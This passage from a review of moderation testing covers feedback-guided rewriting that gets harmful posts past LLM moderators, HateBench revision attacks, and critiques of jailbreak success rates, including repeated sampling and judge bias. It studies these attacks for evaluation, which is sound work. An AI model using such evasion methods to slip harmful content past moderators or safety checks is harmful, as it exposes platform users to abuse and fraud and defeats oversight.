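Multiplying the scores gives a text credit only if it passes and keeps some of its meaning. Averaging them could give half marks to a strategy that removes all the harm or changes nothing.

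*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes the same trade-off for coded language used to avoid automatic detection. The paper defines a point, Majority Understandable Modulation, past which further disguise still helps evade the detector but most readers begin to lose the meaning. A test that counted only evasion would push a generator well beyond that point.

Jian and colleagues report a rate, ASR@Readable, that is stricter than the score that guides the loop. It is the share of rewritten texts that pass the moderator with a *c* of at least 0.5, which corresponds to a rating of 3 on the judge's 1-to-5 scale. A text that passes with a *c* of 0.25 therefore helps its strategy during the loop but counts as a failure in the final rate.

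The word "readable" is slightly too strong. For posts with contact details, a rating of 3 means the details are mostly complete but take considerable reasoning to recover. The judge is also shown the original, which a reader on the platform would not see. However, people who checked a sample of texts above the threshold agreed that most were still harmful.

### What twelve rounds added

For comparison, Jian and colleagues also submitted the 5,002 posts unchanged, with the same instructions to the moderator. This gives a direct miss rate for each of seven large language models.

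| Moderator | Direct miss rate | ASR@Readable after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The average rose by 42 points. A moderator that caught about three in five of the original posts caught far fewer after the generator rewrote them. The models were lenient because their instructions told them to pass a text when the evidence was insufficient. That leniency applied equally to the original and rewritten posts, so it cannot explain the whole rise, though it may have favored indirect texts over the originals.

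The comparison does not show how much of the 42-point rise comes from adapting. The direct test involves no rewriting, so the rise combines the effect of rewriting a post once with the effect of revising it after feedback. The researchers' curves for successive rounds suggest that feedback matters, because success usually climbed quickly in the early rounds after the initial attempt and then levelled off. If a few rounds are enough, an attacker would not need much patience, and a tester could save money by stopping early.

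The loop keeps only strategies that score higher, so the curve can plateau simply because the generator has stopped finding them, even if the moderator has other weaknesses. With a better generator, the curve might keep rising. Jian and colleagues found that the final rate depends heavily on which model does the rewriting, and that the rewritten texts keep much of their effect on moderators not used in the loop.

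The moderators ranked almost the same in the direct and adaptive tests. GPT-5.5 had the lowest direct miss rate and GLM 5.1 the highest, and the four models with the highest direct rates finished in the same order after twelve adaptive rounds. A platform that used the direct test to choose among the seven would have made much the same choice, but it would have underestimated the gap between the leading three and the rest, since Gemini and Qwen are 2.4 points apart in the direct test and almost 10 apart in the adaptive one. These results support the claim that fixed tests understate how often a determined writer succeeds, but give much less support to the claim that fixed tests pick the wrong moderator.

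### Differences between categories and clusters

The seven models were most vulnerable on pornography and least vulnerable on abuse.

| Category | Average ASR@Readable | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 91.7% | 78.9% | 98.5% |
| Gambling and fraud | 89.8% | 71.2% | 97.7% |
| Advertising outside contacts | 82.2% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Spam | 78.0% | 61.7% | 91.6% |
| Abuse | 62.5% | 46.8% | 78.6% |

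Jian and colleagues suggest that the most vulnerable categories are those where people can express the same thing in many coded ways. It is also possible that the harm survives rewriting more easily in some categories. An advertisement for a gambling site still works if the reader can find the site, but a rewrite that hides the hostility of an insult may also remove it, and then the insult no longer hurts. ASR@Readable cannot separate these explanations, because it counts both blocked texts and texts that have lost their meaning as failures. The lower rate for abuse might reflect better moderators, weaker rewrites, or both.

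An overall figure can be misleading. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of any model for abuse (46.8%) and the highest for gambling and fraud (97.7%), so a forum worried about harassment and a marketplace worried about scams would draw opposite conclusions about it.

Averages also hide large differences within categories. In 139 of the 229 clusters, the rate averaged over the seven models was above 80%. Two of the most vulnerable clusters had direct miss rates of zero, so the fixed test would have shown no weakness in either. After the loop, the success rate was 94.2% for posts that directed users to social media contacts and 85.7% for promotions for gambling platforms.

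The exact values for these clusters are unreliable because they do not fit the category averages. The paper's list of the most vulnerable clusters has no pornography cluster above 88.0%, yet the average over all pornography clusters is 91.7%. The two sets of figures probably come from different runs or different groups of moderators, but the contrast between zero and 94.2% is too large for this to explain.

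### Fine-tuning on platform data

The obvious way to improve a weak moderator is to train it on better examples. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on 5,000 posts from a working moderation platform. The posts covered the same five categories, and experts had labelled half of them harmful and half harmless. The researchers ran the full loop against each model before and after the training.

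| Model | ASR@Readable before | ASR@Readable after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved, by about three points. Its rate for pornography fell from 98.6% to 79.0%, but its rates for spam, advertising and gambling rose slightly. DeepSeek-V2-Lite became noticeably worse on spam, where its rate rose from 72.3% to 84.4%.

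These results bear on the repairs that Wen and Kang and their colleagues reported, where no generator could respond to the improved moderator. Jian and colleagues restarted the generator against the retrained moderator, which is a harder test and closer to what a persistent user would do. However, they retrained the moderator on ordinary platform posts, so the experiment does not show whether a moderator trained on the loop's own output would resist another loop. An advocate of generated tests would try that repair first.

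### Other adaptive tests

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured surviving meaning without a judge in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*. In their simulation, two language models play users who have to exchange information that a moderator forbids. One task is to convey a four-digit password without mentioning numbers. The other is to arrange an illegal pet sale, a mild substitute for the drug trade. The moderator, which combines a keyword filter with GPT-4o-mini, stays the same while the users revise their strategies over 50 rounds.

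A round consists of up to five exchanges. If the moderator stops it early, the round scores zero. Otherwise the score is the share of the information that the two users correctly work out from each other's messages. As in EvoHarmBench, a message has to get past the moderator and still carry its meaning. The requirement is stricter here because the recipient never sees a plain version of the message, though the recipient knows what kind of information to expect.

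Over the rounds, the conversations grew longer and the information became more accurate. In the pet sale, GPT-4o completed an average of 136.2 exchanges out of a possible 250, and the weakest model, qwen-turbo, completed 50.5. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell after the 30th round, while that of DeepSeek's model rose. This simulation keeps trying new strategies even when they are worse, so its scores can fall, unlike EvoHarmBench's. Cai and colleagues also asked 40 people to rate some of GPT-4o's successful conversations. The average rating was at least 3.4 out of 5 on most measures, including how well the readers grasped the unstated meaning. The readers knew that the conversations came from a moderated setting, which would have alerted them to look for an unstated meaning.

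*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tests whether a moderator reverses a correct decision after receiving false feedback from a supposed reviewer. The test tries to get hateful text cleared and harmless text condemned. EvoHarmBench contains no harmless posts, so it can detect only text that is wrongly cleared.

The most extreme success rates come from hate speech in English. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 120 hateful texts written by language models and flagged by each of three detectors: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, and an open model called TweetHate. They then used five published methods to revise each text, guided by the detector's responses. The direct miss rate was meant to be zero, so in principle every success was due to revision.

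The most successful method got 96.6% to 97.5% of the texts past each detector, but it often needed more than 200 queries per text. People then checked a sample of the revised texts and found that many were no longer hateful towards the same group, mainly because the method had altered the words that named the group. The researchers ran the method again without letting it change those words. The table's checked rate is the success rate multiplied by the share of sampled texts that were still equally hateful, which is a rough calculation because the samples were small.

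| | Perspective | OpenAI | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, any word may change | 96.6% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Still equally hateful | 73.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% |
| Checked rate | 71% | 90% | 84% |
| Success rate, group words protected | 85.2% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| Still equally hateful | 95.4% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Checked rate | 81% | 92% | 95% |

The unrestricted method has a higher plain success rate than the restricted one against all three detectors, but the ranking reverses after the human check. Jian and colleagues avoid rewarding such false progress by including the meaning in the score from the start.

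Shen and colleagues also measured how much the attack's success depends on feedback from the detector. They trained a copy of each detector, revised the texts against the copy, and submitted the results to the real detector once. The success rate fell to between 20.8% and 49.6%. A moderator that limits how often someone can probe it may therefore be considerably safer than the highest figures suggest. Still, missing even a fifth of the texts would be a serious failure for a detector that had caught all of the originals.

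*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), a replication, largely confirmed these results but found that the original sample had been too easy. For OpenAI's service, Shen and colleagues had set a lower threshold for selecting texts than for deciding whether a revised text had escaped detection, so six of the 120 texts counted as successes before they were revised. On a new random sample, success rates fell by about six points on average, though part of that drop may be due to chance because the sample was so small. The methods ranked in nearly the same order. OpenAI had meanwhile replaced its moderation model, and most methods did somewhat worse against the new one. On the new sample, the least effective method still got 66.7% of the texts through.

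## The case against comparing attack success rates

Attack success rates in published tests of moderators range from about 20% to more than 97%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many rankings of systems or attacks by success rate lack support. Their position paper is about jailbreaks, which get a chatbot to comply with requests it would normally refuse, but most of the argument also applies to moderators. An earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), went further and concluded that researchers generally should not compare success rates across time, settings or systems, whereas the later paper examines the conditions under which they can.

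### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova and colleagues start with an invented medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. These figures describe the people in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat each figure as an estimate of the survival rate in a much larger population. That unknown rate is the estimand, the quantity the researchers are trying to estimate.

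Even perfect estimates would not be enough to decide which treatment is better, because side effects and cost matter too. The comparison can fail even before those are considered, if the two figures measure different quantities. Suppose the researchers had measured two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. Enrolling more patients would make each figure more precise without making the two comparable.

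The paper gives two invented jailbreaks success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. The first certainly succeeded more often in that test, but it is the stronger attack only if both figures estimate the same quantity and that quantity reflects an attack's strength. A reader of a medical paper would see a mismatch from labels such as "two-year" and "three-year". In red teaming, both figures are called "attack success rate", and Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the term ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

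### What a threat model has to specify

To say exactly what a success rate estimates, the paper proposes a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- **Success criterion.** This defines which of the system's responses count as undesirable.
- **Distribution of goals.** This covers the harmful requests an attacker might make and how common each one is.
- **Conditions.** These are the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including the number of attempts.

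An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attacker working under specified conditions achieves a goal drawn from a given distribution of goals, according to a given criterion for success. A real test only approximates this, because it uses a list of prompts in place of the distribution and a human or automatic judge in place of the criterion.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands would be worth comparing if someone knew them exactly. Measurement validity means that the observed rates accurately reflect those estimands. A precise definition is not enough. A researcher could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

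Repeating the same procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison either. If a developer trains a new version of a system on the test's own prompts, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. A valid comparison also sometimes needs different procedures. To measure toxic speech in Canada, for example, researchers would need one definition for both English and French, but different test materials for each language.

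### A threat model for a moderation test

The table applies the three parts from Chouldechova and colleagues to an invented discussion forum. The application is not theirs, as they do not discuss moderators.

| Part | Example for a forum's moderator |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | The moderator labels a text "allowed", but at least two of three trained reviewers, who read it with the preceding discussion, find that it breaks the forum's harassment rule. |
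| Distribution of goals | The goals are the insults and threats that the forum's users want to express, in the proportions in which they occur there. |
| Conditions | The writer has three attempts and learns only whether each one was blocked. The moderator sees the preceding discussion and uses the forum's normal threshold. |

The estimand is the probability that such a writer gets at least one harmful text past the moderator in three attempts. Changing the number of attempts or the harassment rule changes the estimand. CITA gives each finished text one attempt and counts only texts judged harmful, while EvoHarmBench allows twelve rounds and counts every rewritten post, so they estimate different things.

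The success criterion has two parts because on a forum the text itself does the harm. With a chatbot, a prompt that passes a filter still has to elicit something harmful, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of chatbot defences, points out.

The distribution of goals is probably the hardest part to estimate. A forum can count what its users posted, but it has no record of what they wanted to say but gave up on saying, or of the abuse that neither its moderator nor its users noticed.

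### How extra attempts raise the rate

The name "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed. In jailbreak studies it is usually the share of goals that the attacker achieves, and many studies count a goal as achieved if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

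An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Its measured success rate can therefore rise with the number of attempts, even if the attack itself is no better.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak and 0.31 for a rival on the same model. For each request, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings and judged the most promising of the 392, while the rival method got one final response. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two rates cannot show which method is more effective, and suggest that a fairer comparison would give the rival 392 chances as well.

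They also tested Huang and colleagues' claim that the settings themselves made the model less safe. One setting, temperature, controls how much a model's replies vary. On the larger of two chat models, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

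In a hypothetical example, a model at a low temperature always complies with two of ten requests and never with the other eight. At a higher temperature, it complies with each of the ten 20% of the time. With one attempt per request, the average success rate is 20% at both temperatures. With 49 attempts per request, at least one attempt succeeds for 20% of the requests at the low temperature and almost 100% at the higher one.

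### Repeating the request without an attack

Because repeated attempts can raise the success rate on their own, an elaborate attack should at least outperform plain repetition. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing roughly 50 attempts per request, but their baseline sent each unaltered request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In Chu and colleagues' study, the single-attempt baseline for this model was 31%, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

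Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the 83% is not directly comparable with those figures because they used a different judge. They also set the temperature to 2.0, which makes replies unusually erratic, and a judge may mistake an incoherent reply for a harmful one.

A follow-up suggests that this matters. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered requests to the same model at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. When they sent each request once, none of their three automatic judges counted a single success. They then sent each one 100 times:

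| How success was judged | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| No listed phrase of refusal in the reply | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| A language model with detailed instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Both teams took their classifier from Huang and colleagues, so the one in the second row is apparently the one behind the 83%. Its figure is nearly twice the human reader's, so the 83% probably overstates how often repetition produces a harmful answer. Still, asking again raised the rate from zero to somewhere between 40% and 50%, which is a large increase.

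Changing the number of attempts allowed can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on another older model. The first had a success rate of 32% with one response per request, and the second had a rate of 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed at most five responses, the first reached 66% and the second 16%. The change also reduced the second attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

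A moderation classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so resubmitting a blocked post unchanged gains nothing, but rewording it gives the attacker another chance. If each wording had an independent 10% chance of passing, ten wordings would give a 65% chance that at least one did. Real attempts are not independent, because some messages are harder to disguise than others and an adaptive generator learns from its failures. A tester can still measure how much feedback adds by comparing the results with those from an equal number of rewordings made without it.

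A related choice is which version of an attack to report. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two extra figures. The first is the gap between the best version's success rate and the average across versions, divided by the best rate. The second is the share of prompts on which at least one version succeeds. Suppose three versions of an attack succeed on 60, 20 and 10 of the same 100 prompts. The average is 30%, so the first figure is 0.5. If no two versions succeed on the same prompt, the second is 90%. A paper could then truthfully report a success rate of 30%, 60% or 90% for this attack.

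### Requests that broke no rule

Even when two tests have the same estimand, comparing their results is of little use if either test measures it badly. Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests because models complied with so many of the unaltered requests, including 80% to 94% of those in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or the requests were not very harmful. One request in the "adult content" category was "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?" An ordinary answer would not violate any reasonable reading of a provider's rules.

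They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. Many were questions about whether a model *could* do something, such as write talking points for a speech, and didn't include enough information for it to do so. One of the harmless requests was for policy proposals for an unnamed candidate, and the model's sample reply only asked for more details.

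Chu and colleagues presented a success rate above 80% in this category as a failure to uphold OpenAI's ban. Only one of the ten requests clearly violated the ban, so the rate is poor evidence of such a failure. The check covered only one of sixteen categories, and the people who made it were arguing for a position, but they published their reasoning for every request, so readers can disagree with individual verdicts.

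Moderation tests can have the same fault. A seed post may be labeled "toxic" because it broke the dataset builder's rules, even though the tested moderator's policy permits it.

Attack success rates are also difficult to compare between kinds of harm, because nobody has calibrated how hard the requests are. A model might face easy requests for adult content and hard ones for hate speech. If the prompts reflected how often people make each kind of request in real use, a difference between the two rates would at least describe what happens there. When researchers compile the prompts by hand, the difference may only reflect which prompts they chose.

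### Judges that favour one system

Measurement validity also depends on the judge. A judge may tend to miss harmful responses from one system and to flag harmless ones from another. Two equally safe systems can then get different success rates, even if the judge is equally accurate on both overall.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) show in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that the choice of automatic judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. They ran the same jailbreak on two Meta models, collected 520 responses from each, and had eight automatic judges assess them. Six judges put the models' attack success rates within one percentage point of each other, while the other two disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

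| Judge | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 3 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier, a model built to judge jailbreaks, missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's service made the opposite error, flagging 34 Llama 3 responses that the human labels did not count as successes. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or other weapons. One person assigned the human labels, and the HarmBench gap could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. But the reasons for the errors are specific enough that sampling noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

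Sometimes a judge gives no verdict, and the researchers have to decide how to count the attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, counting the judge's refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate against each defence by 7 to 9 points. Most of the refusals were on attacks that had succeeded.

Readers often can't check any of this from the papers themselves. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what counted as harmful.

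### When a single failure is enough

One objection is that many testers do not need a rate. If a moderator passes one text that plainly breaks its rules, the tester has shown that this failure can happen, and the developers can start work on it. The result does not depend on a distribution of goals or on how many attempts it took. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, exempting red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" or uncovers problems nobody had thought of. They direct their criticism at studies that produce rates for comparison. An existence proof still depends on a correct judgement that the text is harmful.

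Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, agrees with the criticism of success rates but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are therefore close to worthless. Kaur calculates how strongly a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a system produces harmful output either 0.1% of the time or, if it is safer, 0.05%. Finding no failures in 520 prompts is only 1.3 times as likely for the safer system, so it is weak evidence. Finding exactly one failure is 1.54 times as likely for the riskier system, which makes it slightly stronger evidence.

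With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the clean result becomes much more informative, because it is about 14 times as likely with the safer system. A single failure in 520 prompts is also more likely with the safer system, since the riskier one would produce about five on average. When failures are common, testers learn more from counting them than from finding one.

Moderators mostly belong in that second group. Their direct miss rates on harmful text are often in the tens of per cent, so finding one more missed insult adds little information. An existence proof is still valuable when it reveals a new kind of failure, such as a form of wording that the moderator had always seemed to catch. But a platform can't choose between two moderators just by knowing that both miss some abuse. It needs to compare their rates, and the objections of Chouldechova and colleagues apply in full to that comparison.

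Kaur adds that a high success rate can be poor evidence even when it is accurate. In one of the paper's illustrations, an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe system and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. Another attack has the same 90% chance against an unsafe system but an 85% chance against an acceptable one. Even five independent failures of this attack would raise the odds less than eightfold. Similarly, a generator that gets text past good and bad moderators alike does little to distinguish them, even if its success rate is high.

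### Four recommendations

For studies that do want to compare success rates, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend four things:

1. Define what the test measures, for instance with a probabilistic threat model.
2. Choose estimands that are comparable and that would support the intended conclusion.
3. Check that complying with the test prompts would really meet the success criterion.
4. Report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack, and correct the rates statistically where its errors differ substantially.

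Researchers have to plan for these steps before they run a test. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers usually cannot repair a flawed comparison afterwards unless the original team kept very detailed records. This is why Chouldechova's team had to run its own experiments. The fourth recommendation is probably the most expensive, because people have to label a sample of outputs for each combination of system and attack.

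Later papers have mostly refined this advice. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing unaltered requests with the same number of attempts as the attack, and reporting how the success rate grows with more attempts. Wan and colleagues suggest checking whether a ranking stays the same when a different judge is used. This costs much less than new human labels, but it cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

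*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) retains the attack success rate, on the grounds that it is widely used, easy to interpret and useful for comparison with earlier work, but compares it with a baseline. The benchmark, from an industry consortium, sends each of 264 requests to a model both unaltered and as part of a jailbreak, and the same judges assess both replies. Across eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one, an increase of 7.57 percentage points.

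The gap in an earlier release was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against taking the fall as a sign that models had become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed. The gap can also be hard to interpret within the new release. Three models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may be robust, but they may also have misunderstood the altered requests, or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks.

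## The case that harmfulness and implicitness depend on who judges

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend counting a judge's errors, which requires correct answers to compare its verdicts with. Most tests use the majority view of a few annotators as the correct answer and count anyone who disagrees as mistaken. But people who read the same text carefully can disagree about whether it is harmful. If much of the disagreement is of this kind, an attack success rate depends partly on who the annotators were.

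### Beliefs and ratings

Careless mistakes should have little to do with a rater's politics or opinions. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts, and then asked about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. Some only implied it, such as one that begins "Where is white history month?"

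Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found those five posts less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so differences on that scale statistically account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Raters who believed that hate speech harms its targets found the posts more racist (0.53), and conservatives found them less racist than liberals did (−0.44). The raters' race mattered much less. Black raters rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white raters at 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

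A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, was closer to ordinary annotation because only six people rated each post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Political leaning was no longer significantly associated with those ratings, though conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did.

These patterns are hard to explain as carelessness, but they do not mean that every rating deserves equal weight. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists may sincerely see nothing wrong with an anti-Black post. Testers can have good reasons to leave that opinion out of the label, but in doing so they are deciding whose view counts rather than correcting a mistake.

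In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, far more raters than the usual three to five, to limit the influence of careless ones. They then dropped 19 raters whose work looked poor, for example because they had given every conversation the same label. Safety experts also labelled each conversation. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority view in 34% of the conversations. In almost all of these (30% of all conversations), the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe.

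A few careless raters out of about 100 can rarely change the majority, so most of this gap probably reflects a systematic difference. The experts, who write the guidelines for such ratings, may have applied them more strictly than the crowd did or noticed problems that the crowd missed. The conversations came from people who were trying to provoke the chatbot, so the 34% is weak evidence about ordinary posts. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet cleanly separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

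### The people a text is about

One way to settle such disagreements would be to ask the people a text is about. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) did this in *ModelCitizens* with 2,520 statements from ToxiGen, so their results are directly relevant to tests that use generated text. For each statement, three members of the group it concerned and three people outside that group rated how toxic it would be to the group. The researchers later added versions that placed the statements in a conversation.

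Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders saw harm that members didn't more often than they missed harm that members saw, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. The reverse was true for posts about Asian people. Some of this disagreement would have occurred even between two sets of three people from the same group, but the ratings of members and outsiders also differed significantly overall.

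The outsiders had to guess how other people would feel, which may explain some of their extra caution. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of generated images, provides some support for this. Its raters scored how harmful they found an image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it. In every demographic group listed, the average score was higher for others, in one case 1.24 compared with 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 4. The same raters can therefore give different labels depending on whether the question is about themselves or other people.

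Members of a targeted group also disagree among themselves. Researchers often measure such disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means that raters agree no more than they would if their ratings were shuffled among the texts. If they disagree half as much as that, alpha is 0.5. On a five-point scale, the calculation can treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. In ModelCitizens, alpha for members and outsiders together ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women.

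Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, measured agreement among members alone by asking Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women about posts containing slurs that some members of their own group have reclaimed. Alpha was between 0.06 and 0.21. The exact values are uncertain because the researchers received only 21 completed sets of annotations, from people recruited through networks for AI researchers. They also chose words whose meaning is unusually contested. Still, the results are evidence against treating group membership as enough to establish a correct label.

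The annotators also said whether they would report a post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. For some posts the answer changed. A generated text has no such author, so people who judge its harmfulness have to imagine one or ignore the question of group membership.

The choice of judges affects an attack success rate. In an invented example, a moderator receives 1,000 generated texts and passes 400 of them. One panel finds 600 of the texts harmful, including 150 that the moderator passed, so the rate is 25%. A second panel finds 750 harmful, including 270 that the moderator passed, so the rate is 36% with no change in the moderator's decisions.

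### One rule or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own view and keeps the differences, much as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation gives people written guidelines to apply, even if their own view differs. Disagreement between annotators may be what researchers want to record in descriptive annotation, but in prescriptive annotation it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate.

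To test the difference, the team randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The annotators agreed 73.9% of the time, but the figures imply that they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because one of the two labels was much more common than the other.

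Annotators agreed no more when given the short definition than when asked for their opinion. A test that gives its annotators only a sentence or two about toxicity is therefore probably collecting their opinions, even if the instructions are worded as a rule.

The main objection to recording many opinions is that a platform needs one rule it can enforce, because it usually has to keep a post up or take it down for everyone. A written rule makes these decisions more consistent, and users can read and dispute it. Röttger and colleagues themselves give content moderation as an example of a task that needs prescriptive labels, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the same advice. On this view, a moderator fails only when it passes a text that breaks the rule, and whoever writes the rule must judge whether it protects the right people.

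This is a good reason to score a moderator against a policy instead of a poll of readers. A policy helps less with implied harm, which written rules are less likely to cover. Röttger and colleagues accept that no guidelines cover every case and that annotators use their own judgement for the rest. Their experiment reports one agreement figure for all 200 tweets, so it cannot show whether guidelines help as much with implied hate as with open hate. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that implied bias is harder to label and cites earlier work on German hate speech in which agreement stayed low even under detailed guidelines.

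The rule also determines which disagreements matter. Annotators for the HateXplain dataset labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of their disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. That distinction affects removal decisions on a platform that bans hate but permits offence, while a platform that bans both can ignore it. Under either rule, a majority label does not show how close the vote was.

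Platforms that enforce one rule can still learn from varied opinions. If members of a group consistently see harm in content that the rule permits, the platform may want to reconsider the rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing a single rule without involving marginalised people can disregard their views.

In a moderation test, labels based on a policy can show that the moderator failed to enforce that policy, while a survey of readers can show what share of them found harm in the texts that the moderator passed. A small panel using a general definition of toxicity shows neither very well, because its members are too few to represent users and are not applying any platform's rule.

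### Three definitions of implicitness

People can agree that a text is harmful and still disagree about whether the harm is implied. Researchers do not share a definition of implicitness. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, call abuse implicit if the text does not immediately denote it, for instance because the writer uses sarcasm or ambiguous terms. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, define implicit hate as coded or indirect language that disparages people for a protected characteristic, such as race or gender. Wiegand and colleagues consider only whether the abuse depends on abusive words.

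Two kinds of text show how far these definitions differ: a sarcastic remark that a man's keyboard is busier than his brain, and a plain statement that members of some minority should not be allowed to become doctors.

| Definition | Remark about the keyboard | Statement about doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and colleagues | Implicit | Explicit |
| ElSherief and colleagues | Not hate speech | Explicit |
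| Wiegand and colleagues | Implicit | Implicit |

A tester could therefore change the share of implicit texts in a dataset without changing any text.

The definitions also differ in how much judgment they require. Anyone with a list of abusive words can roughly apply Wiegand and colleagues' definition. Under Waseem and colleagues' definition, a coded phrase might be implicit to most people but obvious to those who know the code. CITA's definition is closer to Waseem and colleagues', since its annotators rated how far a text conveyed harm through implication, sarcasm or inference from context.

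### Measuring implicitness with ImpScore

In *ImpScore*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to give English sentences a numerical score for implicitness instead of labelling them "implicit" or "explicit". They define implicitness as the gap between what a sentence literally means and what its writer intends. For example, "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" literally reports a difficulty, but the speaker may be complaining about noise. "You are talking too loudly" makes the complaint directly.

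ImpScore first uses a language model to turn a sentence into a list of numbers. It then extracts one set of features meant to represent the literal meaning and another meant to represent the intended meaning, and converts the second set so that the two are comparable. The score is

*I* = 1 − cos(literal features, intended features)

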